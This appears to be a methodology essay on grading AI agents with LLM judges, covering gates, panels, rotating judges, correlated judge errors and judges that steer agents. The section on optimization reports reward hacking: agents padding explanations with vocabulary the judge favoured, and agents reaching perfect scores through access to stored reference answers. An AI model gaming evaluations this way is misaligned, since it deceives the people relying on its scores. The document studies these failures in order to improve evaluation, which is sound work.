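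On mathematics questions, neither judge was clearly more accurate at grading one model than the other, yet applying the same correction to both models still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points when they were practically tied. Evaluators should therefore have experts grade a sample from every agent they compare. If they can't afford that, they should make a weaker claim about the ranking.

### Combining checks with a judge

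Many evaluations run an executable check on each output and also have a judge score it. Suppose two agents get these results, and each agent's judge scores are about the same whether or not the check passed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the executable check (%) | 50 | 70 |
| Judge's average score (0 to 100) | 90 | 68 |
| Total with equal weights | 70 | 69 |
| Judge's average, with failed checks scored as zero | 45 | 48 |

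A weighted total puts A ahead because polished presentation makes up for wrong results, but the total alone doesn't show this. The stated weights can also give a false impression of how much each score affects the ranking. If agents' pass rates range from 40% to 80% but their judge scores range only from 60 to 65, the pass rates determine nearly the whole ranking even when the weights are equal.

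Giving a score of zero to any output that fails a check turns the check into a gate. A gate stops good prose from compensating for a wrong number, and it saves money because the judge doesn't need to grade outputs that have already failed. But it gives a near miss the same score as a useless answer, and if the check wrongly fails an output, the judge can't correct the mistake. Grading errors also add up when a gate has many conditions. If a grader correctly passes each of ten criteria 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass about 60% of perfect outputs.

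Reporting the two results separately avoids both problems but doesn't give the reader one overall ranking. It also doesn't show how many outputs pass both. If 60% of outputs pass the check and 60% get a passing score from the judge, the share that passes both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

For scientific analysis, a gate on correctness is usually the best basis for a ranking, with the separate results next to it.

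### Panels and rotating judges

A panel averages the scores of several judges, which reduces the effect of any one judge's leniency or preference for outputs from its own model family. Usually every judge grades every output, which multiplies the cost by the number of judges.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead. With five judges and 300 figures, the evaluator shuffles the figures and assigns the judges in turn, so that each grades 60. This takes 300 calls per agent, the same as a single judge, while a full panel takes 1,500.

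Their analysis treats a score as the sum of the system's average, the difficulty of the task, the luck of that run, the judge's leniency and leftover noise. Adding tasks reduces every source of error except leniency. Rotating the judges gives each system the same mix of lenient and harsh ones, so differences in leniency no longer affect the comparison. Having the same judge score a given figure for every system makes the comparison more precise.

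The team tested this with five text models that also served as the judges. On 80 chat questions, three different models came first depending on the judge. The full panel ranked Qwen 2.5 7B last, but Qwen's own scores put it in a tie for first. The next table shows how often each method picked a different winner than the full panel did, using five judge calls per question.

| Method | Different winner (%) |
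|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3 |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8 |
| All five judges on one answer | 27.2 |
| Rotating judges | 20.0 |

The panel's top three models were within 0.14 points of each other on a ten-point scale, so frequent changes of winner are not surprising. The comparison also counts only the judge calls, although rotation used five new answers per question while the full panel graded one answer five times. New answers are quick to generate in chat, but not for an agent that takes an hour to analyse a dataset. For such an agent, the judges can rotate across tasks, with one output per task.

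Rotation makes individual scores harder to compare, because a 7 from a harsh judge may reflect better work than an 8 from a lenient one. The evaluator can't tell a harsh judge from one that received difficult figures. Having all five judges grade the same 30 figures would show how lenient each one is relative to the others, and would take 120 extra calls per agent. This comparison needs repeating for each kind of task, because Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on the chat questions but one of the harshest on mental health conversations.

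Neither a full panel nor a rotation removes errors that the judges share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The number of independent judges that would give the same information is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

for k judges whose errors correlate at r. Ten judges with r = 0.21 are worth about 3.5, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could be worth more than 4.8. Ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better in up to 28% of comparisons where the proper analysis found no significant difference.

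*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even stronger overlap on text tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. Its nine judges came from seven model families but were equivalent to only about two independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member.

A bias that every judge shares, such as giving extra points for fluent prose, stays in the panel's average. Expert grades can correct it the same way they correct a single judge's bias.

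### When the judge also steers the agent

An agent can use a judge's feedback to revise its work, as Anagent does with its critic. This can improve the work, but it also makes the judge's score less informative, because the errors left after revision are the ones the judge misses.

Suppose 50 of 100 analyses are bad, and the judge catches 35 of them. If the agent fixes those 35, then 85 analyses are good and the judge passes all 15 that are still bad, so its specificity falls from 0.70 to zero. If it still passes 95% of the good analyses, its overall pass rate is about 96%. Correcting that rate with the old specificity gives 101%, which is impossible, while the true share of good analyses is 85%. Experts therefore need to grade a new sample after the agent has finished using the judge.

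*Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) shows that feedback from a multimodal judge can help find errors in an analysis. Whenever the paper's system draws a plot, GPT-4o writes criteria for what the plot should show, and a judge checks the plot against them without seeing the code. In one case, the first peak in a plot of the cosmic microwave background was near 900 on the horizontal axis instead of 220. The judge rejected the plot, and another agent found that the code had applied the same scaling twice.

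The team also ran ten tasks in which agents had to discover that a standard model did not fit a dataset and find a better model. One dataset had a spectral line with a dip in the middle, which a single bell curve could not reproduce.

| Setup | Tasks solved (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Coding agents alone | 2–3 |
| Agents with feedback based on text and statistics | 4–5 |
| Agents with feedback from a judge that sees the plots | 7–8 |

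The fairest comparison keeps the agents and the judge model the same and changes only whether the judge sees the plots. Showing the judge the plots raised the result from 5 tasks to 7 with GPT-4o as the judge and from 5 to 8 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These gains are promising, but with one run of each task they could be luck. The team had generated the data and knew the right answers, so the final result did not depend on the judge's opinion.

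Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mimosa Framework*, keep the two roles separate on a larger benchmark. Mimosa designs a team of agents for each task, and Claude Opus 4.5 grades the team's work on four equally weighted criteria. The system then changes the team's design, keeps the change if the grade rises, and repeats this up to ten times. Scripts from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, determine whether the final output is correct.

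| Model running the agents | First design (% solved) | After revision (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 30.3 |

The judge's scores, averaged over the three models, rose through the first eight rounds, but by the scripts' count Claude Haiku 4.5 solved no more tasks than before. A reader with only the average might have assumed that all three models had improved. Even DeepSeek's gain is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. Legrand and colleagues did not measure how well the judge's scores predict success on individual tasks, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed beyond giving the system more attempts.

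Stronger optimization can produce entirely false gains. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several examples, mostly from contract review, in systems that repeatedly rewrite prompts to raise a score. In one, the optimizer added vocabulary that the judge scored highly to every explanation. The reasoning score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. Other agents got perfect scores because they had access to stored reference answers.

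The judge's own prompt can be over-tuned too. One optimizer replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained any scores. The software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time, which happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real grades had been, so the system selected the broken prompt. Another judge prompt matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 code folders used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. Since the 54 include the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. (A model supplied the reference scores for those 39, so this is not purely a failure to match people.)

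Wahi recommends letting fixed checks overrule the judge and setting aside test cases that the optimizer never sees. Both are sensible, but the second requires many cases. In the best example, scores rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 unseen ones. The gain on the unseen set amounts to only two cases, too few to show that the improvement generalizes.

The final grade should therefore come from a signal that the agent was not tuned on. Executable checks on new tasks are best where they exist, and expert grades can cover the rest. A judge from another developer is a weaker substitute because it may share the first judge's errors. An independent test also loses its value if the agent's developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions, because the agent becomes tuned to it.

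### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the grading and to see how far to trust it:

- the judge's exact model version and settings, and the date of the run;
- the full prompt and rubric, and the rule that turns grades into a final score;
- everything the judge received, including images and their resolution, references, code and logs;
- the number of times the judge graded each output, and how much its scores varied;
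- agreement with experts on each dimension, with the sample size and the experts' agreement with one another;
- the results of tests for ignoring the figure and for favouring a position, a length or a model family;
- raw and corrected scores with intervals, and whether those intervals include the error from the expert sample;
- any use of the same judge, or a related one, to train the agent or revise its work.
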